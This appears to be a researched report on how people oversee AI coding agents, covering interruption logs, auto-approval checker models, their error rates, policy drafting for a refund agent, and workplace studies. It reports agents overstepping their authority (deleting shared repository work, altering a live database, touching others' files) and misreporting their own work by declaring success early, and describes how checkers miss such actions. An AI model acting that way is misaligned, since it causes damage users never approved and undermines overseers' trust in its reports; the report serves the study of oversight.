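The number of agents people run at once is another sign of how far they have moved towards supervising, because nobody can closely watch several at the same time. Using OpenAI's records, Johnston and colleagues found that during one week of June 2026, 67% of users with business accounts and 64% of those with personal accounts never ran two Codex agents simultaneously. Among OpenAI's own staff, the figure was only 11%. Most users outside the company were therefore still working as operators.

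Some coding agents work alone on a remote server and submit finished code for review, so the reviewer's position is closer to the refund team lead's. In one set of records that Microsoft published, people accepted 67.9% of the submissions from such an agent, compared with 87.1% of those from Microsoft's own staff. Reviewers evidently did not approve everything. Microsoft warns against comparing the two rates directly, partly because the agent's tasks tended to be narrower.

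### When the agent stops itself

An agent can also stop and hand control back without being interrupted. According to Anthropic, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. Claude grouped the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and for the stops in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The table gives the most common reasons.

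| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
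| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about a third of interruptions supplied context or a correction. If that proportion also holds for experienced users, who interrupt 9% of turns, they supply context or a correction mid-task in about three of every hundred turns. Many of the other interruptions are unrelated to catching mistakes. For example, a clerk who stops the refund agent because it is slow adds to the interruption rate without having checked anything.

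The independent records differ from Anthropic's on how often the agent stops to ask for clarification. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code did so in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Some of the difference may come from how questions were counted. In Baumann and colleagues' examples, the agent asks questions through a dedicated tool, whereas Anthropic's method could also count questions in the agent's ordinary replies.

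Neither count measures whether the agent asked about the right things. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moment or ask unnecessary questions. An agent that asked the clerk about every torn seam but never about a customer's third claim would look cautious in the records but miss the cases that matter most.

### How often a person is involved

The data on tool calls from Anthropic's programming interface are broader but less detailed. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible.

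The 73% figure probably overstates active oversight. When Anthropic checked some of Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. One cause of these errors was human-written text that the agent was only analysing. However, some customers may review their agents' work later, in systems that Anthropic cannot see.

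People were also less involved in complex work. Claude classified 87% of calls on the simplest tasks as having human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. The first explanation is less reassuring, since oversight would then be declining because it is difficult rather than because users judged it unnecessary.

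The 0.8% would be a poor guide for the retailer. Almost half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can usually undo an edit, and agents that make many small calls count for more in the sample. The refund agent might make four calls for each request, the last to write to the customer. Anthropic gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action. By that standard, at least a quarter of the refund agent's calls, or 600 a day, would be irreversible.

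### Short turns and long turns

The median turn in Anthropic's Claude Code records lasted about 45 seconds, and this barely changed over several months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45, before falling back slightly.

Other usage records show the same pattern. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed a week of records in June 2026 from 3.2 million users of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding agent. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, measured whole Claude Code sessions instead of turns.

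| Records | Median | Long end |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Code turns | 45 seconds | 1 in 1,000 lasted over about 42 minutes |
| Baumann and colleagues, Claude Code turns | 20 seconds | 1 in 1,000 lasted over 55 minutes |
| Liu and colleagues, GitHub Copilot turns | 63 seconds | 1 in 10 lasted over 6.5 minutes |
| jellyfishresearch, Claude Code sessions | 1 minute | 1 in 1,000 lasted over 94 minutes |

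The median turn length reflects the usual case, in which someone makes a small request and waits for the result. It can stay low while experienced users grow more ambitious, because new users keep arriving with small requests. The longest turns show how far the most ambitious users go. Someone waiting 45 seconds is probably still looking at the screen, but after 45 minutes they have probably moved on to something else.

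Long turns are rare but take up a large share of the agent's working time. One 45-minute turn lasts as long as 60 median turns. In the Copilot records, the average turn took 396 seconds, which is longer than nine-tenths of all turns. If the published distribution is accurate, the longest tenth of turns took up at least two-thirds of agents' working time. A supervisor who sampled turns at random would mostly see short ones and see little of the work agents did alone for long stretches.

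Anthropic argues that better models cannot fully explain why the longest turns grew longer, because the growth was steady and did not jump when new models came out. It suggests that users also came to trust the agent more and gave it harder work, and concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them.

However, a long turn does not always indicate trust. In about 9% of Copilot turns, tools failed and the agent kept retrying, typically calling the model 36 times, compared with a handful in an ordinary turn. Some of the longest turns may therefore come from agents that were stuck while nobody was watching.

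### Who plans and who executes

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from around 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or the agent.

On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. The agent took about eight actions per prompt when the user made most of the execution decisions, and about 16 when the agent made most of the planning decisions.

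The model also rated how well each user seemed to know the subject of the task, which is different from knowing how to program. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can state exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notice the case it gets wrong.

Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the model classified the user's goal as achieved and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests. Novices reached this standard in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Of the sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' ended in failure without a line of code, compared with 5% to 7% of everyone else's. Most of the benefit of expertise came from reaching an intermediate level.

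A programming background mattered less than knowing the subject. In sessions that produced code, the verified success rate was 34% for people in software-related jobs and 29% for people in other jobs. This suggests that a team lead who understands refunds could direct a coding agent to build a refund report almost as successfully as a programmer.

The comparison controlled for the type and estimated value of the task, among other things, but it does not prove that expertise caused the success. The model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. A session that went badly could therefore make a competent person look like a novice. The study also left out sessions that ran without a person taking part, which make up a substantial share of use. Knowing the subject probably helps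 people supervise unattended agents too, but these records don't measure how much.

### What the records cannot show

Records of clicks and messages do not show whether a user is paying attention. In the typical Copilot session with more than one turn, about 80% of the time passed between turns, while the agent waited for the user. The user might have been reading the code or away from the computer. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) used screen recordings to tell such activities apart, with separate categories for watching the agent work and reviewing its output. This method takes far more effort than collecting logs, so it is hard to use for millions of users.

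Records of interruptions also leave out oversight before and after the agent runs, which *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* found to be a large part of developers' work. A developer who blocks the agent from deleting files may never need to interrupt a deletion, and so would seem less vigilant in the logs than someone who takes no precautions and has to interrupt one.

Logs record when an interruption happened, but not whether it came in time. Baumann and colleagues found that in 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last step was to finish its plan, although that step made up only 0.1% of all tool calls. People often seem to step in just before the agent starts making changes, when correcting it takes little work. But turning down a plan is closer to refusing an approval prompt than to spotting a mistake in work already under way.

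The biggest gap concerns mistakes that nobody noticed. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) found 16,118 cases in 20,574 sessions where an agent departed from what its user wanted. It could count a case only if the user objected in the conversation, so it missed problems that users fixed without comment or never saw. In 23% of the cases it counted, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by declaring success too early. That figure includes only the false reports that users caught, and people who have stopped checking each action probably rely more on the agent's reports.

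Finding errors that users miss requires a check that does not depend on them. Baumann and colleagues used a program to scan each batch of finished work for security weaknesses. It found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines where the agent had written virtually all of the code, compared with 0.12 where people had written all of it. Users had interrupted and pushed back at broadly similar rates in both kinds of session, so the interruption rates could not have revealed this gap. The agent may not be responsible for all of it, because the two kinds of session may have involved different kinds of code and a single type of warning accounted for a third of the findings.

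## Tests of software that approves actions in a person's place

Several makers of coding agents now let a second model, the checker, answer most approval prompts. When the agent proposes an action, the checker allows or blocks it, and the user sees only the cases the checker cannot decide. The checker does part of the operator's work, but it can only apply written rules, so the architect has to write more of them.

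The best-documented example is auto mode for Claude Code, which Anthropic launched on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). Unlike plain auto-approve, auto mode checks the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists some of the mistakes that prompted it. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted work from a shared code repository. In another, an agent tried to alter a live database. Anthropic calls these agents overeager, meaning they tried to help but went further than the user wanted.

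### Three tiers and two checks

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

1. The agent may always read and search files, since this changes nothing. Users can add narrow permissions of their own, such as one for a particular test command. Auto mode suspends very broad ones, because the checker would then never see the riskiest commands.
2. The agent may edit files inside the project it is working on. Programmers normally keep a history of these files, so they can review an edit and undo it.
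3. Everything else goes to the checker, including system commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The checker first gives a quick yes or no without any reasoning, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the agent proceeds. Otherwise, the same model reviews the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the quick check, so the second check, which is slower and uses more compute, runs only occasionally.

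The checker reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which Anthropic removed so that an agent could not talk the checker into a bad decision. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that such explanations can also mislead human reviewers.

When the checker blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. At Anthropic's measured rate of wrong blocks, an agent doing only harmless work would take about 5,000 actions to be blocked 20 times. An agent that is blocked 20 times much sooner may be attempting actions that should be blocked, but Anthropic's documentation says the usual cause is that the checker lacks information about the company's systems.

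An unattended agent has no user to ask, so at launch Claude Code ended the run when it reached either limit. It now skips the blocked action and lets the agent continue, so a supervisor needs to read the list of blocked actions afterwards as well as the finished work.

### Two ways to be wrong

A checker can block a harmless action or let a harmful one through. Anthropic measured the first error on 10,000 real actions from its employees' use of Claude Code, and the second on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. Those 52 came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards.

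| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Overstepping actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower check removes nearly all the wrong blocks, but it also clears some actions that the quick check had rightly stopped. Suppose that 20 of every 10,000 actions overstep. The quick check alone would wrongly block about 850 actions and let one or two bad ones through. Both checks together would wrongly block about 40 and let three or four bad ones through. That is about 390 fewer wrong blocks for each additional bad action let through. This trade may be worthwhile if the typical harm is a lost test file, but not if it is a lost customer database.

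Even with both checks, about 40 of the 57 blocks in this example would be wrong, because overstepping is rare. A supervisor skimming the list might conclude that the checker is useless, although it stopped about 17 of the 20 bad actions.

The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4% for wrong blocks. It represents about nine of the 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, compared with a range of about 0.3% to 0.5% for wrong blocks. The set is small because Anthropic can include a case only after somebody catches an agent overstepping in real work. It therefore leaves out actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a checker to catch.

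In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but treated a vague instruction as consent. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a set of proposed code changes, and the agent might overwrite the shared history of the code, which the user never mentioned. At the online retailer, a clerk who types "sort this customer out" has not agreed to refund a $400 order. Anthropic tried rewording the checker's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

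### What a 93% approval rate can show

Claude Code users' 93% approval rate is consistent with both careful and careless review. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and ten are harmful. A careful user refuses all ten, plus 60 harmless ones that they don't want. A careless user refuses 70 at random and, on average, stops fewer than one of the harmful requests. Both approve 93% of the requests. Telling them apart requires knowing what share of the harmful requests each refused.

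In August, Anthropic published results from a coding study of 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research company. In each session, one approval prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so this comparison is between different people and doesn't show the same people getting tired.

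This is much better evidence of careless approval than the 93%. But the testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and people protecting their own company's systems might check more carefully. Anthropic was also testing its own product. The 89% is not evidence that auto mode had improved since the earlier test, because a command planted to look dangerous is probably easier to catch than an agent overstepping while trying to help.

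Auto mode missed 116 of the commands, and the testers refused six of those. Having an equally attentive person review the commands that auto mode approved would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

By August, the approval rate for individual prompts had reached 97%, yet users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before it started work. Some of those rejections were surely about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people still object when they have something substantial to judge.

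Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose the mode themselves, and Anthropic advises them to review the riskiest work by hand, so the manual sessions may have involved more dangerous work.

### When nobody has written the rule down

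An independent test of the checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code produced far worse results. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 128 tasks, such as cancelling computing jobs and deleting old files, in which the request often left unclear what the agent was allowed to touch. On the first run, the checkers approved 54% to 93% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority.

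In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files. The agent included someone else's files, and the checker approved. A colleague in the same office would probably have known to leave those files alone, but neither the request nor anything the agent had read said to do so. There was also no stated rule against 132 of the 143 out-of-bounds actions.

The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and part of the software the agent could touch, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

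| Checker | Out-of-bounds actions let through: original request | With the rule stated | Permitted actions wrongly blocked: original request | With the rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which adjusting a checker's strictness usually cannot achieve. When the agents themselves received the sentence at the start, they proposed no out-of-bounds actions in 384 new runs. However, the researchers wrote each sentence from the answer key, whereas an architect must write rules before knowing which cases will come up, so will leave gaps.

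The samples are small, especially for Claude Code, whose agent went out of bounds only 24 times. Its checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of those 24 actions on three runs, so a single run gives only a rough estimate of its error rate. The test concentrated on vague requests, which makes it a poor guide to ordinary work, although people do make vague requests at work and Anthropic's own misses had a similar cause.

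Using a stronger model as the checker did not reliably reduce misses. They did not fall with Codex or Qwen Code. With Claude Code, they fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer whenever the slower check called it, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. Wrong blocks in a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134. A company that tracked only misses would have mistaken this failure for an improvement.

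Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, found similar failures in other checkers. When they asked one small model for a structured report, it gave no usable decision on at least 117 of 160 requests, each of which counted as a block. When they added a second reviewer to a model that had already done well, the reviewer prevented one wrong approval but rejected 171 valid requests. An architect who adds another layer of review should therefore count the valid requests it blocks.

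### Cursor's and OpenAI's versions

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, made its own checker the recommended default on 29 May 2026, according to Cursor's *Run Modes*. Commands on a safe list run immediately. Others run in a sandbox, an isolated space with limited access to the rest of the computer, and whatever cannot run there goes to the checker. The checker can open files before it decides, for instance to read a script that a command would run. It can therefore use more information than the wording of the command, which does not always reveal the effects, as Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shall We Approve?*

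In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that the checker blocks about 4% of the actions it judges and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Many blocks never reach the user because the agent finds another way.

Some enterprise customers reportedly had roughly 40% of actions blocked before. That figure can't be compared directly with the 7%, because it counts actions and the 7% counts chats. If each chat contains 20 actions and each interrupted chat has one interruption, 7% of chats is only 0.35% of actions. The 4% isn't comparable either, because it leaves out all the actions that never reach the checker. The 40% also comes from a few customers who may have had unusually strict settings. Interruptions probably fell a lot at those companies, but these figures aren't enough to calculate by how much.

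Fewer interruptions do not mean that a checker is safer, because one that approved everything would never interrupt anyone. Cursor's engineers tested their checker on 6,122 labelled actions from their own work and on invented dangerous ones, but Gomes and McPeak do not report what share of the dangerous actions it missed.

OpenAI's paper *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of the checker in Codex with 10,000 actions, of which 720 would previously have needed a person's approval. The checker approved 713 and blocked seven, and the agent found a safer route after four of those blocks. Three decisions reached the user. In a separate test, the checker missed 9.7% of artificial cases of overreach.

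### Writing a policy for the refund agent

These coding checkers compare an action with what the user asked for. That would not work for the refund agent, because the user is the customer, who cannot authorise their own refund. The retailer's designer therefore has to write down whose permission counts, along with all the other information the checker needs.

Anthropic lets companies using Claude Code describe their trusted systems, blocked actions and exceptions in ordinary sentences. Some blocks are absolute, while others don't apply if an exception covers the action or a user asks for that exact action. An individual developer's exception can also override a company's non-absolute block, so an architect who wants to rule out an action entirely has to use an absolute one.

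A first draft for the refund agent might look like this:

| Part of the policy | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Trusted systems | The agent may use the order database, the current returns policy, customers' photos and the refund tool. A customer's message is evidence about a claim, never permission to pay it. |
| Allowed alone | The agent may refund the bank card that paid for an order if the parcel arrived in the last 30 days and all refunds on that order, including this one, come to $100 or less. |
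| Needs the team lead's recorded approval | Any larger or later refund, any refund to a gift card, a customer's third claim in three months, and any claim that mentions an injury. |
| Forbidden | Refunding more than the customer paid, paying anyone else, deleting records, or changing this policy. |
| Exception | Until 31 January, the agent may refund up to $150 for the recalled kettle, unless the claim mentions an injury. |
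| After three blocks on one case | Make no payment, record the reasons and pass the case to the team lead. |
| Accountable owner | The refund team lead. |

The policy also needs an order of priority for its rules. A $60 refund for a customer's third claim fits both the second row and the third, so the designer should state that the approval requirement takes priority. Prohibitions should override all other rules, and a refund that no rule covers should not go ahead.

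Amazon's cloud business, AWS, builds two of those principles into its tool for agent policies. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* says that the software denies any action that no rule permits, and that a rule forbidding an action always overrides one permitting it. Its example lets an agent process refunds under $500. Each rule has to specify who may act, what they may do and under what conditions, and AWS warns against conditions like a "reasonable" amount. The tool turns the plain-language rule into code that checks each request outside the agent. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) says that security, compliance and operations teams can set these rules without changing the agent's code. The architect of a refund agent could therefore be someone who knows refunds well but has never programmed.

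Not every sentence in the draft can become a fixed rule. Software can easily tell that $110 is more than $100, but it is harder for it to recognise an injury when a customer writes only that they "spent the evening in A&E". *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that programmers had written in prose for Claude Code. An automated count suggested that Claude Code's built-in controls could cover 16.6% of them, and human checking pointed to a lower figure. The retailer's designer should build the rules on amounts, dates and cards into the refund tool and leave the injury rule to a checker, knowing that the checker will sometimes be wrong.

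The designer can find many weak points before launch. Jing and colleagues tested each action in four situations, two where it was permitted and two where it was not. The retailer could do the same with one $180 coat refund, changing only whether the lead has withdrawn approval. A checker that blocks everything would then fail as visibly as one that approves everything. Running each case several times is also useful. Cursor's engineers found that when their checker allowed a case six times and blocked it four times, the usual cause was a vague policy or prompt.

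### Where a person should still decide

Anthropic warns that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". It concedes that auto mode may be a step backwards for anyone who already reviews every action carefully. Trębacz and colleagues also caution against treating OpenAI's checker as a guarantee of security.

Some customers set similar limits. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who turns auto mode off when working on live systems and checks each action by hand. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, does not let auto mode approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose and published these accounts, so they are not evidence of what most users do.

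The word "careful" in Anthropic's warning matters because the testers who approved most of the dangerous commands were also human reviewers. If the retailer copied Garner Health's rule exactly, the team lead would have to approve about 600 customer messages a day and would soon start skimming them. The designer could instead require approval only for messages that admit fault or promise money beyond the refund, and let the agent send the rest.

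## Studies inside companies: how jobs are being rearranged

When software takes over approvals, usage logs show little of what the people who used to give them do instead. Studies of whole workplaces show more, because researchers can combine the logs with hiring records, calendars and interviews. Two of the most detailed studies come from Anthropic, which sells agents. One covers its own staff and the other its customers. Independent studies of companies that run many agents are still scarce.

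### Six agent hours for every human hour

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own employer. They interviewed 17 employees and used personnel records, usage logs, calendars, staff surveys, Slack messages and interviewers' notes on job candidates. By August 2026, the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour that people worked.

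Park (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the study, explains how the researchers counted agents. They added up the time of every agent, including helper agents started by other agents, and left out waits of more than 30 minutes. The total came to 240 agent hours per employee per week. They assumed a 40-hour week, so this equals about six agents running throughout each employee's working day. If Anthropic's employees actually work 60 hours a week, the number falls to four.

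Six times the hours does not mean six times the output, because three agents that each work for an hour count as three hours whatever they produce, as 凤凰网's *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗* (2026) points out. The figure also leaves out groups of agents that run entirely on their own, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, so it understates how much agent work the company's supervisors are responsible for.

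Output rose by different amounts in different jobs. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) lists the changes since December 2025: engineers submitted 5.1 times as many code changes each, legal staff processed 3.1 times as many contracts, salespeople closed 1.7 times as many deals and recruiters made 1.4 times as many hires. A lawyer who went from ten contracts in a 40-hour week to 31 would have less than 80 minutes for each, down from four hours. That may be enough if the agent does the routine drafting and the lawyer spends the time reading, but the number of contracts doesn't show whether it is.

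Anthropic's sales were growing quickly, so some of these increases would have happened anyway. To isolate the effect of agents, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who started using coding agents with 74 who didn't, following the same people from month to month. Output jumped after adoption. The method accounts for lasting differences between engineers, such as some always writing more code than others, but not for changes that happen at the same time as adoption. For example, a new project might lead an engineer both to start using agents and to write more code that month. Wilmers and colleagues warn that "tool adoption is not random" (quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior*, 2026).

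They also compared agents' code with code the same engineer had written by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. Engineers later removed or reverted both kinds at the same rate. This is reassuring about the mistakes people found, but code with an undiscovered flaw isn't removed, so it counts as a success.

### Managing agents becomes part of the job

Meta-work is the work of managing agents rather than doing the task itself. At Anthropic it rose from 10% of employees' interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Employees wrote specifications for groups of agents, set one agent to review another's output and built an agent to sort the requests they received from other agents. Dominguez reports that the number of written standing instructions for agents grew from a few hundred to 8,500 in a year, while the number of staff tripled.

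The 22% is the share of sessions classified as being about managing agents. An automatic classifier read a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries and labelled each as concerning either the work itself or the management of agents, so a five-minute session counts as much as a five-hour one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, incorrectly describes the figure as the share of their time that employees spend managing agents.

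The classifier looked for tasks such as writing standing instructions, planning work for other agents and building monitors, most of which are the architect's work. An accountant who checks an agent's spreadsheet line by line is supervising it, but the classifier would probably record the session as spreadsheet work. The total share of sessions that involve overseeing agents is therefore likely higher than 22%.

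Some people's jobs changed completely. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, describes a product design team that wrote short texts for Anthropic's website, such as the greetings Claude's users see. In spring 2026 the team began using AI to write them, and its members moved to writing prompts for Claude and tests of its performance. They went from doing a task to deciding how an agent should do it and how to check the result.

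A year earlier, Anthropic's engineers had described a job closer to an operator's. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025 for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. They preferred to hand over tasks that were easy to check or where mistakes mattered little, and they worked closely with the agent on the rest. The two studies asked different questions, so they can't show exactly how much delegation grew over that year.

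### How long it would take to read everything

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write. They counted the tokens, the small units of text that a language model produces, and assumed 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute:

hours = tokens × 0.75 / (250 × 60)

Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the results by department. In engineering and research, reading all the output would take 424 hours per person per week, though a week has only 168. That implies about 6.4 million words, or 8.5 million tokens, per person. The last column of the table shows how much of the output someone could read in ten hours a week.

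| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Words | Share readable in ten hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 180,000 | 83% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 390,000 | 38% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 645,000 | 23% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 6.4 million | 2.4% |

These estimates could be too high, since nobody needs to read a draft that the agent replaces a minute later, and an engineer may only need to see the finished change. They could also be too low, since people checking code or contracts for mistakes usually read more slowly than 250 words a minute. But the engineering figure would have to be more than 40 times too high for an engineer to be able to read everything in ten hours.

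In marketing, a person can still read all of the agent's output, but it takes nearly a third of the week. In the legal department, reading it all would mean giving up most other work. In finance, it would take more than the whole week, so people have to choose what to read, such as the largest payments and any accounts that don't balance. Engineers have to rely mainly on tests, automatic scans, limits on what the agent can access and reviews by other agents.

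Reading a random sample of the output remains useful even for engineers. Someone who reads a random 2.4% of the output has a 2.4% chance of seeing any particular mistake. But if the agent makes the same mistake in 100 scattered places, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 91%. Sampling will therefore almost always miss a single disastrous command, but it can uncover a repeated error, such as the refund agent misreading the returns policy for lamps.

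The online retailer's team lead has more to read than the accountants. If the refund agent writes 400 words about each of its 600 daily cases, reading it all would take 16 hours a day.

### Is human attention really the bottleneck?

In Anthropic's interactive sessions, agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become "the bottleneck for agent output".

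The 80% figure would be misleading if it included sessions left open after people went home. The count of agent hours excludes waits of more than 30 minutes. If the 80% figure does too, nights and weekends cannot explain it, but lunches and short meetings could. The median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, partly because the company has grown, and an agent may be waiting during many of those meetings.

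The share of waiting was about as high among GitHub Copilot's users, most of whom probably had far fewer agents than the Anthropic engineer who described the job as directing "an army of Claudes". It is therefore hard to tell from the waiting share alone whether Anthropic's staff are overloaded.

It is also unclear how much the waiting matters. Hochstein notes that the study does not cover whether keeping agents busy is important to the business. An idle agent costs little compared with an idle employee. When the retailer's lead leaves a $180 refund waiting for an hour, a customer waits an hour, whereas the retailer loses $180 if the lead hurries to clear the queue and approves a false claim. A company that tried to reduce waiting for its own sake would reward people for hurrying.

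The interviews are better evidence that attention is scarce. One engineer complained that agents ask for trivial help as urgently as for serious help, and compared this to a child treating an unopened juice box as an emergency while another child has a bleeding finger. Hochstein connects this to an argument safety researchers made more than 20 years ago, that a machine working with people needs some model of what they know and are doing. Without one, it can't judge when to interrupt. An architect can partly make up for the lack of such a model by ranking requests in advance. The retailer's designer could put claims that mention an injury at the top of the lead's queue and gift-card queries at the bottom.

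### Fewer junior hires

Juniors made up 27% of the people Anthropic hired into technical departments in early 2025 and 9% by mid-2026. Their share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. In other departments, about a quarter of new hires were still junior.

Anthropic tripled in size within a year, so it probably employs more junior engineers than it used to, even though their share fell because it added experienced ones much faster. As a rough illustration, suppose a company grows from 1,000 people to 3,000 while technical staff fall from 61% to 56% of the total, as Token Runner reports they did at Anthropic. With the junior shares above, its junior technical staff would grow from about 130 to about 235, while its more experienced technical staff would triple.

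In an April 2026 survey, around a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software managers said they were hiring less because of AI. This is direct evidence of what the managers believed, but other causes may have contributed, such as a famous, fast-growing AI company's ability to attract experienced applicants whom most employers can't. According to Bot Mutiny, researchers quoted by the Guardian also questioned the study's motives and framing, at a time when the newspaper expected Anthropic to go public within weeks.

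Broader US data show a similar trend. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed records from ADP, the country's largest provider of payroll software. After accounting for firm-wide shocks, they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% in relative terms, while employment of experienced workers stayed stable. Dominguez cites another study, by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, of 62 million workers at 285,000 firms. In early 2023, junior employment began to do worse at firms that adopted AI than at other firms, mainly because the adopters hired fewer juniors. Few companies used agents then, so agents can't have started the decline, although they may have added to it.

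### Judgement or expertise?

Anthropic's interviewers now write more about candidates' autonomy and judgement, and devote a smaller share of their notes to knowledge of a particular field. In Anthropic's coding records, users who knew the subject did better, which seems to conflict with this shift, but most of their advantage came from reaching an intermediate level. A manager might therefore prefer someone reasonably good at five subjects to an outstanding specialist in one.

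However, checking an agent's work may require more expertise than directing it. Building an agent takes little time compared with validating its output, according to MIT Sloan's *What effective AI leaders already know*, which reports on a presentation by two of the school's professors, Katherine Kellogg and Rama Ramakrishnan. The article also advises companies to have experts in the subject do the validation and to reward them for it. Kellogg has developed teaching cases with leaders at technology companies, banks and other firms. Teaching cases and a talk are weaker evidence than a field study that measured the time spent on each task, but unlike Anthropic's studies, they come from people outside the AI companies.

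Their advice would change how the retailer budgets for a new agent. If the designer takes two days to build a version that handles lamp returns, the company might need to free the team lead for two weeks to test it on old cases. A manager who considers only the building time will probably expect the agent to start work as soon as it is built.

### What Anthropic's customers reported

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) covers 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude. According to Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026), the researchers chose a wide range of companies rather than a sample that represents the economy. The companies included startups built around AI, century-old businesses, manufacturers, hedge funds, law firms and trucking companies.

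All 58 companies were Anthropic's customers, so the sample probably leaves out companies that tried agents and gave up on them. There were only 66 interviews, so at least 50 of the companies supplied just one. For most companies, therefore, the only account comes from a single manager or employee and can't be checked against a colleague's. The interviews can reveal arrangements and problems that nobody has thought to count, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common these are.

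Companies reported few layoffs, but about two-thirds had hired fewer people because of AI, according to *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. Nine had cut outsourced work in areas such as software, customer service and law. Only two had eliminated jobs entirely through automation and laid people off. Much of the burden therefore fell on contractors and job applicants, who may easily be missing from a study of current staff.

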